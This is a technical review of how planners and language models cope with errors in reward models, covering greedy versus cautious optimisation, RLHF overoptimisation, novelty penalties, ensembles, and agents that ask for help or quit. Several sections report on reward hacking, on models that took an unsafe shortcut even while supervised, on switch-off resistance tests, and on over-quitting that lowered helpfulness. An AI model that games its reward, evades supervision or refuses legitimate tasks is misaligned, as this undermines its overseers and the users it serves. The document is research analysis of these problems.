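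### Wide margins

Greedy planning works well when the reward model's errors are small compared with the differences between options. If the best option leads every other by at least Δ, and every estimate is within Δ/2 of the truth, the greedy agent chooses the best option and has no regret. In the first digit task, naming a familiar digit correctly earns 0.75 more than asking for help, the next best action. The greedy choice is therefore correct whenever every prediction is within 0.375 of the true reward, which helps explain why greedy agents are so accurate on familiar digits.

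Wide margins also make extra data more valuable. Suppose two options differ by 0.5 and each observation has noise of standard deviation 1. A greedy agent picks the wrong option 16% of the time with eight observations of each, 2.3% of the time with 32, and about 0.003% of the time with 128. Going from eight observations to 128 therefore cuts the rate of mistakes by a factor of about 5,000, while the general guarantee, which shrinks with 1/√n, improves only fourfold.

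Some errors in a reward model don't affect the choice of action. If the model overrates every action in a dark corridor by 3, it still ranks them correctly. Building on this, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyze single decisions in *Pointwise or Pairwise* and bound the regret of both greedy and pessimistic choices using only errors in the predicted reward differences between actions in the same situation.

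A reward model can be fitted to predict each reward or to predict the difference between two rewards in the same situation. Predicting differences removes errors caused by disturbances that affect all actions in a situation equally, but it can make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better.

This tolerance doesn't fully carry over to an agent that takes many steps. If the agent can choose whether to enter the dark corridor, overestimating the reward of everything inside by 3 may lead it to enter.

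### Smooth rewards and certainty equivalence

When an agent chooses a quantity, such as a speed, there may be no margin between neighbouring options, but errors can still cause little loss if the reward changes smoothly near its peak. Suppose the true reward for driving at speed x is 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2 with a reward of 4. A reward model that predicts 4.4x − x² leads a greedy agent to drive at 2.2. The model predicts a reward of 4.84 at that speed, and the true reward is 3.96. The prediction is wrong by 0.88, but the agent loses only 0.04 compared with the best speed. If the error in the coefficient doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the loss quadruples to 0.16.

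Control engineers call it certainty equivalence when a controller treats its estimates as exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed this for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus noise, and whose costs are quadratic. They proved that the extra cost is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, once that error is small enough. An earlier method that explicitly allowed for error had a guarantee proportional to the error. Reducing the error tenfold thus reduces the certainty-equivalent bound a hundredfold, but the earlier bound only tenfold.

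Their result concerns errors about how the system moves and assumes the cost function is known. The speed example shows how the same effect can arise from errors about rewards, and how much reward a cautious planner can lose. Suppose the agent knows only that the coefficient of x lies between 3.6 and 4.4. A worst-case planner uses 3.6 and drives at 1.8, while a greedy planner that uses the midpoint drives at 2. The table shows how much each loses compared with the best speed.

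| True coefficient | Greedy, speed 2 | Worst-case, speed 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The greedy planner's largest loss is a quarter of the cautious one's. This advantage depends on the reward having no sudden drops. In Bastani and colleagues' dose example, the reward drops to zero just past its peak, so a very small error in the dose loses the entire reward. Driving slightly too fast into a bend may cause the same problem.

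### Good results with wrong rewards

Pessimistic agents can also do well for reasons unrelated to their reward estimates. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that pessimistic agents trained on fixed datasets still learned to perform well on many standard benchmarks when the rewards were replaced with wrong ones, such as zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward.

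The researchers attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people usually collect data. A pessimistic agent has a long-term incentive to stay in situations that the data cover. In some benchmarks, a simulated robot has to keep moving, and the episode ends if it falls. Staying within the data then mostly means staying upright, whatever the rewards are. A greedy planner that believed the reversed rewards would have good reason to fall as soon as possible, because it would expect every further step to lower its total reward.

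The finding made high scores on these benchmarks weaker evidence that a reward model was accurate, since an agent could get them with plainly wrong rewards. Heewoong Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, later built a dataset on which an agent's performance would better reflect the quality of its estimated rewards.

The protection also depends on the recorded behaviour being good, as in the bandit example where the agent knew the good option well. If the data came from careless drivers, an agent that stayed close to it could learn to drive carelessly.

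### Checking a greedy policy before trusting it

The greedy guarantee has to allow for the worst-estimated option because nobody knows in advance what the agent will choose. Once the agent has a plan, a designer who knows where actions lead can calculate how often the greedy policy takes each action in each state and compare this with the data. In the derivation's notation, the regret is at most b(a*) + b(g), and this comparison shows whether b(g) is small. If it is, the policy can do badly only by missing a better policy that the data cover poorly, which a pessimistic agent could miss too.

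The delivery robot's greedy route fails this check because it crosses the black floor. The half-room robot's policy passes only if the designer accepts data about plants on the left as evidence about plants on the right. The designer needs to know about the room and its owners to judge this. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deploying a learned policy and collecting more data if coverage is poor.

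A designer can also plan separately with each model in an ensemble. If the same policy is best under every model, greedy and k-of-N planning both choose it, and caution doesn't reduce the reward. Caution does reduce the reward when the models disagree about the best policy and the greedy choice is right. In the botanical garden, for example, the risk-averse robot watered ordinary plants somewhat less often than the risk-neutral one.

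Caution can reduce performance much more if the agent is cautious by staying close to recorded behaviour. Buckman and colleagues analyse such a method, related to KL regularisation, whose penalty depends on how far the policy departs from the data and doesn't shrink as the data grow. Even with unlimited data, the method may never find the best policy. The penalty's strength runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 − γ or above the method copies the recorded behaviour, so a strength of 0.01 is enough when γ is 0.99.

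Their experiments include a case where greedy planning was clearly better. The game was Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the recorded player had mixed good moves with random ones, agents that took the data at face value played almost perfectly, while the pessimistic agents barely improved on copying that player.

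## Language models optimised against a reward model

For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and a reward model scores the answer. The task often ends after one answer, so the language model doesn't have to plan ahead. But there are an enormous number of possible answers, and the reward model's training data include very few of them.

A prompt can be novel, as when a reward model fitted to everyday requests has to score legal arguments. An answer to a familiar prompt can also be unusual, meaning that the language model would seldom have given it before optimisation. Most research concerns unusual answers, and a method that handles them may still fail on novel prompts.

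### From comparisons to a policy

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so developers usually collect comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model relates the scores to people's choices. For a prompt x and answers a and b,

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r̂(x, b) − r̂(x, a)))

When *a* leads by one point, people prefer it 73% of the time, and when it leads by three points, they prefer it 95% of the time. Developers fit r̂ to maximise the probability of the recorded choices.

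The last step of RLHF is to train the language model on the reward model's scores. This step can matter more than the model's size. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

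Training usually includes KL regularisation. The language model's policy π maximises

E[r̂(x, a)] − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy, typically the language model as it was before this step. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and a larger η (eta) means a weaker penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) × exp(η r̂(x, a)) / Z(x)

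Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When η is 1 and one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7.

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. An answer can become at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy. The KL divergence from that policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.5 when N is 32 and 10 when N is 60,000.

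Best-of-N is greedy because it takes the answer with the highest estimated reward in the sample and makes no allowance for error in the estimate. The term fits KL-regularised training less obviously, since the trained policy still samples its answers. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls a method greedy if it optimises the current reward estimate subject to the KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's distance from π₀, not on how uncertain the reward is, so the policy treats two answers alike when they have the same score and the same probability under π₀, even if the reward model's data contain thousands of answers like one and none like the other.

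### When a higher score means a worse answer

In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 that the third answer gets for an irrelevant feature. The scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the third answer scores highest even though it is the worst and the least likely.

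| Method | Share of third answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| KL-regularised, η = 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| KL-regularised, η = 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| KL-regularised, η = 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Best of 16 | 28% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Best of 64 | 73% | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With either method, mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. Stronger optimisation moves probability to the third answer, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

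Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's outputs.

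The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score well:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the d where it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the gold score peaked at N = 32, it would return to its starting level at about N = 60,000.

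Larger proxies and more data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

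The optimizer's curse alone does not explain the decline. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score still adds half a point of quality on average. For quality to fall, errors must account for a growing share of the highest scores, as they do in the example with three answers.

The prompts all came from one broad collection of instructions, so the decline reflects unusual answers rather than novel prompts. The gold standard was a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and unlike human raters, it labelled every comparison consistently.

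### Overoptimisation in 2025 and 2026

Later work shows that this rise and fall in quality is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common. If the proxy's scores are too high by the same amount for every answer, for example, best-of-N still picks the best answer in the sample.

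*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% (42 correct) to 33% (28 correct). Chance could account for part of that drop, but a comparison on 320 examples after training leaves little doubt that the model became less accurate. It got 141 examples wrong that it had got right before training, and only four right that it had got wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

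The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in practice. A training run can look healthy because its reward keeps climbing, while the model's results on other evaluations peak and then decline. Verbose, confident-sounding answers are a typical symptom.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. Collecting new human feedback and refitting the reward model slows overoptimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each round brings a smaller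 gain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data lets a developer optimise. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

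where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The highest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

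More data therefore allows very little extra optimisation. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to three million raises the useful KL divergence from 13.3 to 15.6 and the maximum gain by only 8%. Optimising beyond the useful divergence risks fitting the policy to the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The close fit is surprising because real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, while the rewards in the theoretical model are independent.

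### Why KL regularisation can make greedy methods efficient

These results might seem to call for pessimism, but Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that KL-regularised training can learn efficiently using plain reward estimates. Their argument starts from the formula for the best policy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, exp(η r̂) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does its average Z. Therefore

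exp(−η) ≤ π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ≤ exp(η)

for every prompt and answer, whatever the reward model predicts. Greedy planning normally needs data that cover every policy the planner might choose. Here, the planner can choose only policies within this factor of the reference, so data that cover the reference policy also cover the rest, up to that factor.

The penalty also limits the loss from small reward errors. Wu and colleagues show that the loss, measured on the regularised objective, is at most η times the average squared error in the reward under a policy within the same limits. This bound is at most η exp(η) times the average squared error under the reference policy. If η is 1 and a typical error is 0.1, the loss is below 0.03. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, the number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε grows with 1/ε, rather than with 1/ε² as in ordinary reinforcement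 learning.

This efficiency depends heavily on η. The table shows the limiting factor and the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues' theorem requires for a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. It assumes a million candidate reward functions and data that match the reference policy exactly.

| η | exp(η) | Comparisons required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 20,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | about 300,000 |
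| 5 | 148 | about 300 million |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 13 trillion |

At η = 1 the guarantee is useful, but the policy stays so close to the reference that it can't improve on it much. At η = 10 the exponential factor is 22,000, so the guarantee has no practical value. The factor depends on η multiplied by the range of the rewards, so η = 1 with rewards from 0 to 10 gives the same result. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, and greedy training may need far less data than the theorem requires.

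Their experiments don't settle this. They simulated a choice among six fixed actions with η at 1 and compared greedy learning with optimistic methods. The greedy method had slightly higher regret. The agents kept receiving feedback, and the comparison included neither a pessimistic method nor a language model.

### Finding the best answer when it has a clear lead

Kang argues that even these guarantees understate how well greedy methods perform. The loss in Wu and colleagues' theorem counts every deviation from the ideal probabilities, including deviations for answers that nobody will use. If a developer only wants the reward model to identify the best answer, the relevant loss is the difference in true reward between the best answer and the one the model scores highest.

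Kang assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats every other answer by at least a fixed margin. The expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). Reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes only a fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas it would take a hundred times as many comparisons if the number grew in proportion to 1/ε. If the agent keeps collecting feedback, its total loss stays bounded however long it runs.

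The exponential rate can still be slow. The answer with the highest score may be one that the reference policy almost never gives. If it appears once in a million answers, about two in every million comparisons between two answers will include it, and developers would need about 350,000 comparisons for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

Kang's simulation also uses six actions, in a problem chosen so that the best action always leads by at least 0.2. With up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the falling loss better than one proportional to 1/n, explaining 88% of the variation on a logarithmic scale compared with 66%. Kang acknowledges that the simulation does not meet all the theorem's conditions. They require a margin under every candidate reward function, but one candidate scores all actions equally. The margin is also doubtful for real text, because a good answer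 usually has paraphrases that are almost as good, although choosing one of those would reduce the reward only slightly.

Both sets of guarantees rest on two stronger assumptions. The first is that the true preference or reward function is among those the developers could fit, which rules out a systematic bias towards long answers that no amount of data would remove. The second is that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the data, which rules out novel prompts.

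The limit on probabilities still holds on a novel prompt, because it applies to any scores between 0 and 1. If the reference model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, training with η = 1 can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. With η = 10, the limit is about 2.2%. So strong regularisation protects a model on novel prompts if its reference policy already behaves well there, whether or not the reward model is right.

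### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

KL regularisation holds the policy back from all changes, good or bad. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, and use the lowered scores in best-of-N sampling. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. It should do this well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The new score is

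r̂(x, a) − λ × (squared error of the predictor)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Exploration methods use the same kind of error as a bonus, to draw agents towards novelty.

Larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones on the training task but gave slightly worse results, because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers. What the predictor was trained to copy affected results more than its size did. When Yu and colleagues trained it to copy a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their method.

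In the main tests, a language model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers to each problem. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which mostly covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

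| Score used | GSM8K: best, final | MATH-500: best, final | BigBench-Hard: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The GSM8K result concerns unusual answers to familiar kinds of prompt. In that test, the penalty prevented most of the decline, and combining it with the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues say accuracy improved steadily with N, but it fell from 82.6% to 81.1% by N = 512.

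The other two columns provide rare evidence on novel prompts, and they favour caution more strongly. With 512 samples, choosing by the reward model alone gave wrong answers to almost all of BigBench-Hard. The penalty alone beat the combination on both novel sets, so adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. However, "novel" here means novel to the predictor. The reward model was trained on a separate dataset, so GSM8K may have been unfamiliar to it as well.

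Part of the benefit may come from format. The prompts told the model to end with its answer in a fixed form, and Yu and colleagues observe that the penalty favours answers that do so. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from the reward model's top rank out of 1,000 to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct answer in the required form from 976th to first. BigBench-Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score well above 1.7%, so many of the answers the reward model chose there probably lacked a final answer that the grader could read. Following instructions matters, but a penalty that detects bad formatting might not detect a dangerous answer that is well formatted.

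The best penalty strength also varied. On GSM8K, the best mix gave 80% of the weight to the penalty and 20% to the reward model, while on the novel sets the penalty alone did better than the combination. Yu and colleagues advise a stronger penalty where the reward model is less reliable, but a developer often can't tell how reliable it is on prompts nobody has graded.

### What the theorem about the penalty assumes

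Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting with one prompt, where each answer is represented as a list of normally distributed features. True quality is a weighted sum of the familiar features, which are those that vary in the predictor's training data. The reward model weights these correctly but also gives weight to unfamiliar features, which have no effect on quality.

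Let ρ be the variance of the score's irrelevant part divided by the variance of true quality. On average, ordinary best-of-N achieves a fraction

1/√(1 + ρ)

of the quality of the best answer in the sample, whatever N is. If ρ is 3, it achieves half. With a suitable penalty, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit as N grows. The quality of the best answer keeps growing, roughly with √(2 log N), so the fraction lost shrinks towards zero. This happens slowly, because multiplying the best answer's quality by 1.4 takes an increase in N from 512 to about 262,000.

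In this setting, ordinary best-of-N never gets worse as N grows, because its performance is half of a quantity that grows with N. The theorem therefore shows that caution achieves gains that greedy selection misses, but it doesn't reproduce the decline that the penalty prevented in the experiments.

The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Lavaland had the same bias, since its only new terrain was harmful. An original proof or an unexpected but correct diagnosis would have unfamiliar features for good reasons, but the penalty would still lower its score. Because the theorem fixes the prompt, it covers only unusual answers, not unusual prompts.

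### Ensembles that share their mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward-model ensembles in reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. They first showed that one reward model is not enough, because optimising against it could fail to improve the score from another fitted to the same data. Ensembles did better than single models, and worked best when their members were pretrained separately, rather than differing only in the random starting point from which they were later fitted to comparisons. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns from general text.

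Even the better ensembles didn't eliminate overoptimisation, because their members made similar errors. Suppose, for example, that each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging m models leaves a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/m, which is 0.6 with five models and never falls below 0.5. Using the lowest score instead of the average doesn't remove the shared part either.

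*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on its average reward converges to the policy that is best for the members' shared mean. This removes overoptimisation if the mean is correct, but if it is biased, adding members only makes the policy follow the bias more exactly. Some shared bias is likely because members often start from the same pretrained network.

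This creates a trade-off with compute, because separate pretraining is the part that uses the most. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less. One puts several heads on a single shared network. Another adds a different set of small trainable matrices (LoRA) for each member, and one comparison found this more effective against overoptimisation. A third averages the parameters of several models into one. This may make the scores more reliable, but it leaves a single model, with no disagreement for a cautious planner to use.

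Yu and colleagues' penalty needs only one reward model and two extra network passes per answer, and it can flag an unfamiliar answer even if every model in an ensemble would agree on it. But it can miss differences that the reward model's features don't represent. Their experiments did not include an ensemble, so they don't show which method works better on novel prompts.

### Safety objectives that the reward leaves out

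*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) tested language models on rewards that leave out safety, using small grid worlds converted into text. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden one that also reflects safety. In one world, the agent can take a short cut through a hazardous area, and the observed reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present.

All four language models tested took the shortcut whether or not anyone was supervising. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. Training smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward widened the gap between the two rewards, because the models settled on strategies that earned reward before they discovered safer ones.

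Some of the other scores are easy to misread. In a world where the agent might resist being switched off, one model earned a high hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. GPT-5-mini played a boat race badly by either measure. It stepped back and forth between two squares, which looks like an exploit, but it averaged only 9.4 on the observed reward, against 24.1 for a model that completed laps. The prompts also withheld the objective, and telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0.

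The designers specified these rewards rather than fitting them to human comparisons, so the study is evidence about misspecified rewards, not about extrapolation. Caution about reward estimates would not correct the misspecification, because every member of an ensemble fitted to unsupervised runs would correctly predict a high observed reward for the short cut, and a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would not discourage short cuts once the data contained enough of them.

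## Asking for help, stopping and falling back

The planners described so far choose every action from reward estimates, whether they trust or discount them. An agent with a novelty detector can instead ignore the estimates in unfamiliar situations and hand control to someone else, quit the task or use a safe fallback.

Plaut argues for this approach in his research agenda. He doubts that people can supervise every agent constantly, because there will be too many agents and people may be too slow to check each action. Another AI system could do the checking, but it might misgeneralise too. He would rather have agents recognise unfamiliar situations and call for supervision themselves, so that one person could oversee many of them. The agents would also need to act cautiously until help arrived.

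Plaut wants designers to use the approach in training, so that the agent is uncertain what its objective is and has a reason to ask. He accepts the objection that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty, and he does not offer the approach as a way to catch such agents.

### What each approach needs in advance

| | Planning cautiously over reward models | Asking for help or falling back |
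|---|---|---|
| To recognise a problem | Reward models that disagree about the danger | A measure of unfamiliarity and a threshold |
| To respond | Knowledge of where actions lead, and a tolerable option | A mentor who can answer in time, or a policy that is safe everywhere |
| If the novelty is harmless | Acts normally when the models agree | Asks or stops anyway |
| If every reward model makes the same mistake | Acts on the mistake | Can still stop, if the situation looks unfamiliar |

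The agents in the digit tasks learned the value of their help action from rewards, whereas a designer who uses a novelty detector has to specify how the agent responds to novelty.

Asking also provides information, unlike cautious planning. Suppose the delivery robot could ask someone who knows which of its five reward models is right. It would then take route A under the first four models and route B under the fifth, for returns of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 4. These average 7.6, compared with 5 for always taking route A. A robot that weights the models equally should therefore ask if asking reduces its return by less than 2.6.

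Extreme caution can discourage a robot from asking for help, even when asking is the only action that would resolve its uncertainty. A robot that plans only for the worst model would never ask if asking carried a penalty. Its worst-case reward is 4 if it takes route B without asking, and 4 minus the penalty if it asks. If it averaged the two worst cases instead, it would accept a penalty of up to 1.5.

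### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this approach on the video game where Langosco and colleagues had found that agents ran to the right-hand wall and ignored the coin. They trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the wall, and a second agent, the expert, on levels where it could be anywhere. On the second kind of level, the first agent could ask for help at any step, and the expert would choose the action for that step. They compared rules for when to ask by the average reward the agent earned over 1,000 levels at each rate of asking.

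Five of the rules used the agent's action probabilities. Under one, for example, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a probability below a threshold. All five did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall, and seldom when it came across the coin on the way.

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a neural network that scores how anomalous an input is compared with the training data. When it scored the screen image, it barely beat the first five rules, perhaps because a coin covers very few pixels. It did better when it scored the agent's internal features, but still only about as well as a rule that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step.

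To see how much better a rule could do, they trained two more policies on the test levels, which a real designer would not have, to choose between the agent and the expert at each step. Both policies did far better than every other rule, and better than the expert alone. The policy that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the first agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

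Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin. In training, the agent could collect every coin by running to the wall, so it didn't need to recognise coins. A detector that relies on those features can't register a change in the coin's position. The explanation is plausible, but training a classifier to find the coin from the features would test it more directly.

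### Why asking at random times can work

Plaut summarises results from Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment but had the expert take over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The baseline decides at random at the start of each level whether to hand over, so its average return lies on a straight line between the agent's and the expert's. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD did better than this baseline.

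Two simple rules did. One asked for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step, which was the random baseline in 2024. Plaut describes even the best results as a moderate success.

The fixed-probability rule works because the agent is more likely to ask for help the longer a level lasts. If the probability is 1% per step, an agent that finds the coin after 50 steps has asked for help in about 40% of cases. An agent that misses the coin and stays at the wall until step 500 has asked in more than 99% of cases. The agent therefore gets help more often on levels where something has gone wrong, even though the rule uses no information about the level.

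This works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent and it got there after 50 steps, then about 60% of the time it would die without asking for help. Plaut suggests making this change to the game to test rules under more dangerous conditions. The rule based on action probabilities might also do badly there, because agents using such rules in the 2024 study mostly asked for help when they were already at the wall.

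The ensemble's failure shows that a designer can't assume a standard novelty detector will detect the change that matters. It is not direct evidence about the ensembles that cautious planners use, because these agents have no reward model.

### Quitting in language-model agents

The probabilities that language models assign to their answers can help predict when they are wrong. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer did not match how often the answer was right, but it still helped predict which answers were right, especially in more capable models. For example, if a model gave a probability of 0.9 to all its correct answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones, the probabilities would be inaccurate, but asking for help whenever the probability was below 0.85 would catch every mistake.

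*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt could make language models stop when a task became risky. It used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates software tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and patient records. The user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator is designed to create situations in which the model being tested will fail.

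They ran 12 models with three prompts. The first was the standard prompt, the second added that the agent could quit at any time, and the third specified when it must quit, for example if it couldn't rule out negative consequences for any available action. The third prompt also told the agent not to quit if another action was definitely safe, or if it could safely gather more information. Under that rule, the delivery robot would take route B instead of stopping.

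In one task, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent sent the money to the first address. With the second prompt, it noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

Another language model scored every run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. The second prompt raised safety by 0.17 on average and hardly changed helpfulness. The table shows the effect of the third prompt compared with the standard one. The group averages are calculated from each model's scores.

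| Models | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six proprietary | 39% | +0.64 | −0.10 |
| Six open-weight | 10% | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| All twelve | 25% | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The average loss of helpfulness is only 0.03 partly because several models rarely quit. The five models that quit more than a quarter of the tasks lost 0.15 points of helpfulness on average and gained 0.73 points of safety. GPT-4o lost the most helpfulness, 0.31. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and lost only 0.015, but it had little to lose because its helpfulness started at only about 1, a score that means there was a small chance it had done what the user wanted.

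The safety score rises partly because of how it is calculated. An agent that quits before taking any risky action gets the full 3 points, so more quitting almost inevitably raises the score. It is harder to tell whether the agent quits the right tasks. The benchmark consists of tasks designed to contain a risk, so it doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a clear and harmless request.

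The experiment also lacks a control prompt that asks for safety without mentioning quitting. Plaut, one of its authors, acknowledges that the improvement may come from telling the agent to be careful and not from the option to quit, and he plans to add this control. It is particularly important because agents with the standard prompt could already stop by giving a final answer, which is also how quitting works, so the quitting instructions only told them when to stop.

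The study by Bonagiri and colleagues is reasonable evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can change how readily a model stops. However, all 12 models predate 2026, the tools were simulated, and the study concerns ambiguous instructions rather than rewards extrapolated to new situations. The researchers call quitting a coarse response and suggest that agents should also learn to ask clarifying questions.

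### The Heaven or Hell problem

Detectors and prompts might improve, but some uncertainty would remain that no agent could resolve alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions and no information about which state each one leads to. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either state.

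In one of the two possible versions of this world, the agent has at least an even chance of choosing Hell, so its expected loss over T steps is at least (T − 1)/2. Trying an action would reveal where it leads, but too late for the agent to use the information. Caution doesn't help either, because the two actions have the same worst case.

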